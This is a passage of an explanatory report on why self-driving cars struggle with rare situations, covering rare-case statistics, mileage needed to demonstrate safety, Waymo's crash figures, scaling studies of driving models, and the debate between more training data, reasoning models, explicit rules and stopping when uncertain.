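where *R* is the average distance between encounters of any kind. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of case and a fleet meets each one once per 100 million miles. It then meets one or another of them every 100,000 miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is 40 encounters a week, although any particular kind turns up only about twice a year.

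If engineers completely fix one of the 1,000 kinds of rare case, the fleet has a thousandth fewer encounters, and the average distance between the rest rises from 100,000 miles to about 100,100. Fixing every kind the fleet meets in its first 100 million miles helps much more. By then it should have met about 632 kinds, and the other 368 together would come up about once every 272,000 miles, which is still about 15 times a week.

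The last few kinds take longest to find. For a 95% chance of having met all 1,000, the fleet would need to drive almost a billion miles, compared with 300 million for a particular one. Statisticians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set by buying items at random. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies it to recorded highway traffic. With enough recordings, a developer can be confident of having captured every category that occurs above a chosen frequency, but not every rarer one.

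Simulation does not necessarily supply the rare cases that road driving misses. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer who simulates 10 billion miles based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, then checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. By the formula above, the recordings would lack about 37% of the kinds of case that occur once per 100 million miles, and the road tests would lack about 90%. The simulations could repeat and vary the recorded cases a hundred times over without including the missing ones. The developer would then believe the car was safe, but too much uncertainty would remain to be confident of it.

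### Estimating what nobody has seen

A company cannot count the kinds of case it has never met, but it can estimate how often its cars will meet one. The method comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who developed it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If a fleet has recorded *N* unusual events, and *N*₁ of the kinds among them appear exactly once, then

*P*(next event is of an unseen kind) ≈ *N*₁ / *N*

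Suppose a fleet has recorded these 50 events:

| Kind of event | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Cones across a lane | 18 |
| Officer directing traffic | 5 |
| Badly towed vehicle | 5 |
| Flooded lane | 3 |
| Closed gate | 3 |
| Four other kinds | 2 each |
| Eight other kinds | 1 each |

Of the 50 unusual events in the tally, eight are the only one of their kind, so the chance that the next unusual event is a new kind is about 8/50, or 16%. This is because an event picked at random from the tally has no match among the other 49 only if it is one of those eight, and the next event should be new to the fleet about as often. If the fleet records an unusual event every 100,000 miles, it should meet a new kind about once every 625,000 miles.

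A company may also care about kinds of situation that its cars have met too few times for the software to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing estimate to these kinds by setting a minimum number of examples for each. If the software needs at least three examples of a kind, the tally above gives an estimated 44% chance that the next event will be of a kind the cars have met fewer than three times.

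The estimate depends on how engineers sort the events. If they divided flooded lanes by depth, they might turn one kind with three examples into three kinds with one example each, and the estimated chance of something new would rise from 16% to 22%. The estimate also assumes that the next event comes from the same mix of driving as the earlier ones. A tally from city streets would have been a poor guide to what Waymo's cars would meet on freeways. The estimate also doesn't measure how much harm new kinds of events do.

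### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, used two examples to show why a developer's progress depends on how many kinds of surprise there are. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and the developer tests it for a billion miles, but there are 100 kinds of surprise in one example and 100,000 in the other. The table adds two cases in between and assumes that engineers perfectly fix every kind they meet.

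| Kinds of surprise | Miles between encounters with each kind | Share of kinds met in 1 billion miles | Miles between surprises after the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | Over 99.9% | About 22 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100,000 | 100 billion | 1% | 1.01 million |

All four cars start out equally dangerous and drive the same distance. The developer of the first makes it almost free of surprises, while the developer of the last fixes about 1,000 faults and makes it only about 1% better. Koopman concluded in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to achieve acceptable safety by driving and fixing each failure as it occurs.

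Most of the argument assumes that the world resembles the bottom of the table and that each fix covers only one kind of surprise. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of his 2018 slides, though he has since become more confident about the first assumption. The second may be wrong if engineers can make a car slow down for anything it does not understand, since that one fix may deal with thousands of kinds of surprise, including many that no car has met. The huge number of possible combinations on a street is therefore not enough to prove the argument.

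A developer could check the first condition with its own records. After a billion miles, the company with 100 kinds of surprise would have recorded each about ten times, and almost none would have occurred only once. The company with 100,000 kinds would have recorded about 1,000 events, 99% of them the only one of their kind. Waymo's publicly known failures don't much resemble the second company's, since its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes. But this is weak evidence against a heavy tail, because regulators and reporters are more likely to notice a failure that repeats.

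More recently, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares training data to a record of a million lottery tickets. The chance of winning the US Powerball grand prize is about 1 in 292 million, so the record would almost certainly omit the grand prize, the most important fact about the lottery. Koopman thinks companies probably won't solve this problem by training in the foreseeable future. But he writes that a company doesn't have to catch every rare case, only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk.

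In the meantime, robotaxi companies rely on remote staff to handle what the software can't. Koopman argues that this works only if the car recognises that it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Even when a car does ask for help, the answer can be wrong, as it was for Waymo's car on East Oltorf Street in Austin.

### The curse of rarity

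Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous events are so rare, and driving so complex, that a neural network has trouble learning from the few examples it gets. They see this, rather than the shape of the tail, as the main issue.

A network learns through many small changes to its internal numbers. At each step, the training software calculates how those numbers should change for each example in a batch, then averages the results. If only one example in a million contains a dangerous event, a batch of 1,000 will usually contain none, and the average will consist of small, random-looking corrections that contain no information about danger.

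Liu and Feng put this in terms of variance, a measure of how much the average jumps around from batch to batch. Let *ρ* be the share of examples that contain a dangerous event. Then

variance using all examples ≥ (1 / *ρ*) × variance using only the dangerous ones

With *ρ* at one in a million, an average that includes everything needs at least a million times as much data to be as steady as one that leaves out the ordinary driving. The comparison holds under two conditions:

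- Ordinary driving contributes nothing on average to the correction the network needs.
- The size of the corrections does not depend on whether an example is dangerous.

The second condition is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's weights are still random. Later, once the network handles ordinary driving well, ordinary examples should produce small corrections and dangerous examples larger ones, which would make the problem less severe than the formula implies. Liu and Feng acknowledge that both conditions are simplifications and say neither has to hold exactly.

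The formula also suggests training mainly on the dangerous events as a remedy. Developers already give extra weight to uncommon examples, but according to Liu and Feng, the usual techniques work when common examples outnumber rare ones by less than about 1,000 to 1, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. Developers also have to decide which events to include. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that crashes alone may not be enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing. Near misses are much easier to find than crashes, as Cruise's records of pedestrian conflicts show.

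Koopman's problem and the curse of rarity can occur separately. If there were only one kind of rare danger, there would be no heavy tail, but a network might still struggle to learn from a handful of examples. The curse would hardly matter if there were 100,000 kinds and an engineer could fix each with a written rule after seeing it once, but the developer would still have to find them all. A rule that keeps a car stopped after it hits someone avoids both problems.

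### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

Finding a rare failure is a different task from measuring how safe a fleet is, which can take far more driving. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves against US drivers, who were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Both worked at RAND, a US research organization. They gave three answers:

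- **275 million miles** without a single death, to show with 95% confidence that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers. This is the three-times rule again, since human drivers went about 92 million miles per death.
- **8.8 billion miles** to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%.
- **11 billion miles** to show that cars with a 20% lower death rate really were safer, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference.

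At the time, the Google project that became Waymo had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 500 years for the last test, and concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone.

Fleets have since grown enough to change part of that conclusion. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, nearly 90% of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. That is close to the first of Kalra and Paddock's figures, but their test allows no deaths, and Waymo's summary doesn't separate fatal crashes from those that cause serious injuries. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet would take decades to reach the other two figures. Cars much safer than human drivers would need far fewer miles. By the same formula, a fleet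 with half the human death rate would need about 1.1 billion.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so fewer miles are needed to compare a fleet's rate with that of human drivers. In September 2026, Waymo said its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance. It put the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about 3 for Waymo and 58 for the human drivers. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few Waymo crashes. For three recorded crashes, the usual 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below 58.

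The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the underlying data and used methods that have appeared in peer-reviewed journals. It also adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The human benchmark includes everyone who drives in those areas, not only sober, attentive drivers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped. The benchmark leaves out freeways, so the 95% figure does not measure how safely Waymo's cars drive on them.

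The advantage also varies by type of crash. Among crashes with any reported injury, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer collisions with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end collisions. In many of the rear-end collisions, another driver may have hit the Waymo car from behind, which better software can do little to prevent.

### How a good average can coexist with repeated failures

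When Waymo announced two recalls on one day in November 2026, Rivers contrasted the company's reported 95% reduction in serious crashes with its cars' trouble staying stopped for police officers. Both can be true, because a crash rate does not include dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. None of the school-bus violations covered by a Waymo recall caused an injury, and neither did any of the 24 reported entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo's updates put the reduction at 92%, then 94% through March 2026, then 95%. During that period, it also recalled its cars over floods and construction zones.

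Even a failure that does injure people may barely change the average if the situation is rare enough. Suppose human drivers have the same crash rate everywhere, and call that rate 1. Suppose that a driverless fleet has a rate of 0.04 on ordinary roads but 100 in some unusual situation that makes up one mile in 10,000. Its overall rate is then

0.9999 × 0.04 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.05

This fleet has 95% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but in the unusual situation it is 100 times as dangerous as they are. Fixing the fault completely would raise the reduction only to 96%. A person choosing how to cross a city should care mostly about the overall rate, while a road worker who works behind traffic cones every night has more reason to care about the rate in that one situation.

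As a fleet grows, people see more of such failures even if the risk per mile stays the same. A failure that happens once per 100 million miles occurs about twice a year in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, and it would occur about 20 times a year in a fleet ten times as large.

A rare fault also accounts for a larger share of the harm as ordinary crashes become less common. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash per 90 million miles. Suppose they acquired a fault like the one Cruise found, and that every resulting collision caused a serious injury. If the fault caused a collision once per 10 million miles, serious crashes would be ten times as common as they are now, and Waymo could still report 48% fewer than human drivers have. If it caused one per 100 million miles, serious crashes would nearly double, and the reported reduction would still be about 90%.

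## Which rare cases does more training data fix?

More training data fixes a rare case when the recordings show the right response and training rewards the model for reproducing it. This is true for many unfamiliar objects and some new arrangements of familiar things. More data helps less when human drivers disagree or break the law, and least after a collision, because hardly any recorded drivers have been in one. Experiments with large driving datasets support parts of this answer, but most measured average driving performance without scoring rare cases separately.

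### How driving models improve with scale

A scaling law is a measured relation between a model's error and its size, training data or computing power. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in driving, using 84 models trained on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received five seconds of recorded motion and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The models worked from positions, lane lines and traffic-light states that perception software had extracted, so the study cannot show whether more data helps a car recognise a new object.

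The researchers scored each model by its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to what the road users actually did. With *C* as the computing power spent on training, the lowest loss followed a power law plus a constant:

*L* = *a* × *C*⁻ᵇ + *F*

The first term shrinks as computing power grows, but the floor, *F*, stays the same. The researchers could not tell whether the floor reflected how unpredictable people are or the limits of the data and inputs they used.

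With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving models need more data relative to their size than language models do because they must capture less common kinds of driving, but the researchers did not test this.

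Models trained with more computing power also failed less often in simulated driving. The researchers put each model in charge of a simulated car for 30 seconds and counted a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Several earlier studies had found that better predictions did not lead to better driving. The test scenes were chosen to be interesting and diverse, but the study gives one total for all of them. It splits its prediction results by type of road user, not by how rare the situation was.

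Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, got less encouraging results at the chipmaker Nvidia. They tested end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images directly into a path, with training sets of 16 to 8,192 hours. They measured how far the predicted position three seconds ahead was from where the human driver actually went. For their smaller model, the error after *h* hours of data, as a share of its highest value, was roughly

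0.543 + 1.358 × *h*^(−0.396)

The formula gives 0.58 at 8,192 hours, which implies that even unlimited data would reduce the error by only another 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimated that a 5% reduction would take 273,000 more hours. But a larger model reached the same error with only about 3,000 hours, so the small model's size was partly responsible for the floor.

About 92% of the data showed a car keeping its lane. After 8,192 hours, the error was 0.88 meters for lane keeping, 1.54 meters for lane changes and 1.73 meters for turns. Lane changes and turns are less common than lane keeping but hardly rare, and the study did not score rare cases.

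In Nvidia's simulator, the models drove about a kilometer between failures after training on 256 hours of data, and training on more data did not increase that distance. The test covered only two quiet highway scenes, where the main challenge was to stay on the road. One likely reason more data did not help is that a model trained to copy good drivers has few examples of how to recover from its own small mistakes.

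### Collecting rare scenes on purpose

Developers can also choose which data to add. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted recordings of human driving into 23 types of scenario. They added examples of two types that their model handled badly, while keeping the total size of the training set the same. The table gives the average distance between the model's path and the human driver's, with the number of examples in brackets.

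| Scenario | At first | After the first increase | After the second increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-road lane change | 0.788 (4,972) | 0.711 (7,218) | 0.529 (21,836) |
| Side road to main highway | 0.786 (643) | 0.653 (1,485) | 0.593 (2,569) |

Zheng and colleagues concluded that adding chosen scenarios works better than adding data indiscriminately. They did not test this against adding the same number of random examples, but their scaling law allows a rough comparison. Across all scenarios, error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.188. At that rate, cutting the error by a third would take about eight times as much data, or some 15 million more examples on top of the original 2 million. For side-road lane changes, about 17,000 chosen examples were enough to cut the error by that much. This comparison assumes that the rare scenario would otherwise have improved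 at the average rate.

Both scenarios are routine maneuvers that human drivers usually get right, and the researchers had thousands of recordings to choose from. Stranger events are much harder to collect. To build *WOD-E2E*, a public dataset of such events, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) designed software to search Waymo's driving logs. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, the software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The finished dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each.

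The search criteria for Waymo's dataset included roads closed for construction, uniformed people directing traffic, and flooded roads. Waymo's cars failed in all three situations in 2026, after the company published the dataset. It isn't known which recordings Waymo used to train the software in its cars, but a complete lack of examples cannot explain those failures.

Training on the rare scenes helped only a little in Waymo's own test. Xu and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini model on the new dataset, which raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22 out of 10. Using more cameras added another 0.08, and combining several predicted paths added 0.09. The training portion had only 2,037 segments, so the test doesn't show what effect a hundred times as many would have.

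### Why average error can fall while rare-case driving does not

Rare scenes hardly affect a model's average error, just as they hardly affect a fleet's crash rate. If the average error on ordinary driving falls from 1 meter to 0.9 while the error in the rarest 0.03% of scenes doubles from 3 meters to 6, the overall average still falls by almost 10%.

Distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of danger. A path half a meter to the left may be harmless, while one half a meter to the right may hit a cyclist. A distance score also counts it as an error when a model safely does something different from the driver, such as slowing down behind an obstacle that the driver went around.

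Xu and colleagues therefore had people rate three possible paths for each critical moment. A model's path gets the rating of the best path close to it, and the score falls as the model's path moves farther away. Among the models that outside teams submitted, a lower distance error was only loosely associated with a better rating. But the ratings have weaknesses too, because breaking a safety rule normally lowers a path's rating by only two points out of ten, and a model whose path is far from all three still scores 4.

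In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed people a planner's path next to the human driver's in 151 of these scenes and asked whether the planner's path added any danger. Software and human reviewers then sorted the dangers into 32 kinds.

| Planner | Average distance error | Paths that added a threat | Paths that added a collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
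| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner whose paths were closest to the human drivers' paths added a threat most often. Of the paths rated highest on Waymo's scale, 40% still added one. These figures exaggerate the physical danger, because the 32 kinds of threat include poor-quality driving and the reviewers counted risks that might never lead to a crash. The three planners also differ in ways other than distance error. Still, a developer who chose the planner with the lowest distance error would have picked the one that did worst on this test.

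Luo and colleagues added the hazards in the *ExceptionDrive* benchmark to the images afterwards, so there is no human path to compare with. They instead measured how much each planner changed its path when a hazard appeared. On average the planners moved their paths sideways by only 0.2 to 0.7 meters, which is rarely enough to get around a blocked lane. The planner that entered the danger area least often dates from 2022, so newer designs had no clear advantage. Academic planners like these usually train on far less data than a robotaxi company has, which limits what the result implies about cars on the road.

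Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained driving models on up to 80,000 scenes to examine how more data changes what happens inside them. They then trained simple classifiers to identify, from the models' internal numbers, where each model predicted other vehicles would go. More data reduced collisions, though the improvement leveled off after about 20,000 scenes. The models also got better at ignoring distant vehicles. But in near-collisions, their internal signal about the vehicle they were going to hit became strong only in the last second.

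The models had also learned shortcuts. When the researchers removed all other vehicles, which should have made driving easier, the models left the road more often. They had apparently relied on other cars to tell where the road went, which works in ordinary traffic and can raise an average score.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the model's internal predictions, either correcting a mistake or making another vehicle seem to be on a collision course. The planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases, often to a safer one. So in many of these scenes, the model could plan well enough once it had the right prediction. This suggests developers should add data showing vehicles that become dangerous, and score the model on how early it predicts the danger.

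### What a training example would have to contain

**Novel object.** A perception system that sorts objects into categories needs labeled pictures of the new object. Koopman describes an early system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or near construction zones. More pictures of people in yellow would probably have solved that. An end-to-end model may need only unlabeled recordings of drivers going around the object. Neither kind of data helps if the sensors don't detect the object, as may happen with a thin chain. For a flooded road, the training data would have to include the depth of the water, which a camera doesn't record.

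For an **unusual configuration**, the training data has to cover that arrangement or enough similar ones for the model to generalize to it. The best evidence that models can generalize this way also comes from Zheng and colleagues. They left two scenarios out of the training data, one of which was steering around an obstacle at highway speed. After training on 50,000 examples of other driving, the model did badly at this scenario. After 2 million, it did better at it than at similar scenarios it had trained on. It had combined what it learned about high speeds from some recordings with what it learned about obstacles on slower roads from others.

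This is encouraging for cases like the badly towed pickup, since a model might combine what it has learned about towing and about objects that stick out into a lane. But the experiment's missing scenario was a mixture of two familiar maneuvers, while the pickup required a different prediction of how a towed vehicle moves. Training on thousands of properly towed vehicles may strengthen the wrong prediction. More data also cannot fix a design that discards information, as Uber's did in Tempe with an object's tracking history.

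**Rule ambiguity.** The example has to contain the correct answer, and human drivers may not supply it. Suppose that 20% of recorded drivers pass a stopped school bus. If a model gives passing a probability of *p*, its average loss is

−0.2 × ln *p* − 0.8 × ln(1 − *p*)

This is lowest when *p* is 0.2. More recordings of the same drivers will bring the model's estimate closer to 20%, not to zero. A planner that always chose the most common action would stop in this case, but it would drive on wherever most drivers do. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, at least three human drivers passed the stopped school bus before the Waymo car did.

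Developers can remove the illegal examples or penalise the model for copying them, but then a person decides the rule and the data only helps teach it. Zheng and colleagues found that their model's score for obeying traffic rules rose unevenly as the data grew, which they attributed to training that never directly scored rule-following. Copying works better where the law doesn't specify what to do, as at a junction with broken lights.

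To learn what to do after a crash, a model would ideally train on recordings from cars that had just hit somebody, with the person's position marked even where the sensors could not detect them. Hardly any such recordings exist, and in those that do, the human driver may have gotten out to look, in which case the car's data would not show what the driver saw. The published tests don't measure post-crash behavior either. Baniodeh and colleagues counted a collision as a failure whatever the car did next, and none of the named categories in Waymo's long-tail dataset covers the aftermath of a crash. A model could therefore improve on both without learning to stay still after hitting someone.

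### The case for knowledge from elsewhere

Developers of large driving models do not expect to record every rare case. A person who had never seen an elephant on a city street would still slow down for one, because they know about elephants from other sources. A model trained on text and pictures from the internet has also learned something about elephants, floods and police officers. If it can apply that knowledge while driving, the number of rare situations in its driving data matters much less.

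In Waymo's long-tail competition, models that reasoned in language before choosing a path gained more from additional datasets than models of another type. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning allowed these models to use general knowledge that does not depend on how a particular street looks. Driving data may also be cheaper to collect than it seems, because a model can learn from other cars' driving. Baniodeh and colleagues found that ten miles of observing other vehicles were as useful as two to three miles of driving by Waymo's own staff.

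In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compared four driving models that reason in language with three that do not, using a new collection of 1,000 unusual scenes, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. Three of the four reasoning models scored higher than all the other models. Nvidia's Alpamayo 2 scored highest, at 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning. A score between 3 and 5 means roughly that the car ignored an instruction or drove at the wrong speed, so even the better models had plenty of room to improve.

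Wagner and colleagues also checked whether the models' planned paths matched their written reasoning. For example, the reasoning might call for slowing down and steering left because the lane was closed, while the planned path continued straight ahead at the same speed. Across ten reasoning models, including general-purpose ones, the path matched every written action in only 3% to 50% of scenes, and in 14% for Alpamayo 2. When the two disagreed, the written action was usually the better one, and carrying it out typically improved the driving.

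The models had evidently learned more about the rare scenes than their driving showed, so developers may be able to improve them without new recordings. But when the researchers turned the models' written reasoning into nonsense, the planned paths changed only a little. The reasoning models' advantage may therefore come mostly from their size or training rather than the reasoning. A sensible written explanation is also weak evidence that the car is about to drive sensibly.

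Reasoning also takes time, and *DriveMind* (2026) describes failures in which a hidden road user appeared between two slow updates and the car kept acting on an outdated assessment. Language models can also describe things that are not there, so *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) recommends continually checking their output against the raw sensor data and the map.

*Patronus* (2026) combined a reasoning model, for judgments such as when to wait for a gap in traffic, with layers of explicit rules. The car collided in 4 of 36 simulated drives. It averaged 7 mph and stood still almost half the time, partly because it had to wait for the model's first answer. The test was too small and slow to settle whether the combination works.

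### The case for requirements and a decision to stop

Koopman argues that a car may handle a situation badly if the training data does not represent it well enough, no matter how common or rare the situation is on the road. The hardest examples are ordinary things whose meaning depends on context. At a stop sign on a fixed pole, a car stops and then goes. If a road worker is holding the sign, the car has to stay stopped until the worker turns the sign around. Any large dataset contains stop signs, poles and people, but the right action depends on how they are combined. In the 2026 conference slides *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman calls it "impracticable" to train on enough such cases.

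Koopman also doubts that retraining always fixes a problem once a developer has found it. He cites the Austin school district's attempt to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning is partly to blame, because it is hard to work out which data would remove an unwanted behavior from a single large model.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, similarly linked the school-bus failures to what she sees as Waymo's growing reliance on end-to-end learning, according to *Waymo school bus austin safety robotaxi*, a copy of a 2026 article in The Verge. She called this approach "faddish" and "still nascent". Older designs relied on separate modules and explicit safety rules, and Waymo says publicly that it combines the two approaches. Waymo's account of the faulty update in the recall report neither confirms nor rules out Cummings's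 explanation.

No amount of training data would have removed Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking, because Uber's engineers chose to include it. Koopman therefore goes beyond the evidence when he writes that any mistake made without an equipment defect is, by definition, a sign of too little training. Cases like Uber's strengthen the argument for explicit requirements, because somebody has to find the bad rule and replace it.

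The best argument for written requirements is that some choices depend on values. A recording can show that a driver crossed a solid line to get past an ambulance, but not how much risk would justify doing so. A panel at a 2026 engineering congress, summarised in *Embodied AI in Action* (2026), argued that safety sometimes has to override strict obedience to the law, and wanted developers to publish a ranking of principles that makes clear when. Written rules can also help with perception. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) uses general rules with exceptions to correct a detector's mistakes in simulation. For example, a system might use such a rule to infer that a traffic light is red because all the cars facing it have stopped.

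However, written rules can also miss rare cases, because the people who write them have to foresee the situations in which they will apply. Several of the recalled faults came from rules or priorities that suited most situations but not all. The safety engineers propose a general instruction to slow down, stop or ask for help when the software is uncertain. This could cover thousands of situations that nobody has listed, but only if the software can detect its own uncertainty.

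Two sets of experiments suggest that a driving model's uncertainty can sometimes predict its failures. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated drives by how uncertain the model was. The model failed in 1% of the most confident tenth of drives and 15% of the least confident tenth. This signal is useful, but if a car stopped whenever its confidence was that low, 85% of its stops would be needless. The roads were new to the model but probably similar to those it had trained on, so the result does not resolve Koopman's concern about overconfidence in unfamiliar situations.

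*Centaur* (2025) measured the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. One warning method, at its most sensitive setting, caught 75% of a planner's failures but judged only 62% of all scenes correctly. At its least sensitive setting, it judged 82.5% of scenes correctly but caught only 11% of the failures. The right setting depends on how dangerous it is to stop on a given road.

Asking for help also works only if somebody answers in time. Koopman notes that remote staff may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a complicated scene, and that they need enough control over the car to resolve the problem. They can also be wrong, as they were in Austin, and many cars may need help at once. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic across San Francisco when a power outage hit the city in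 December 2025. Stopping may have been reasonable for each car alone, but hundreds of cars stopping together created a new hazard.
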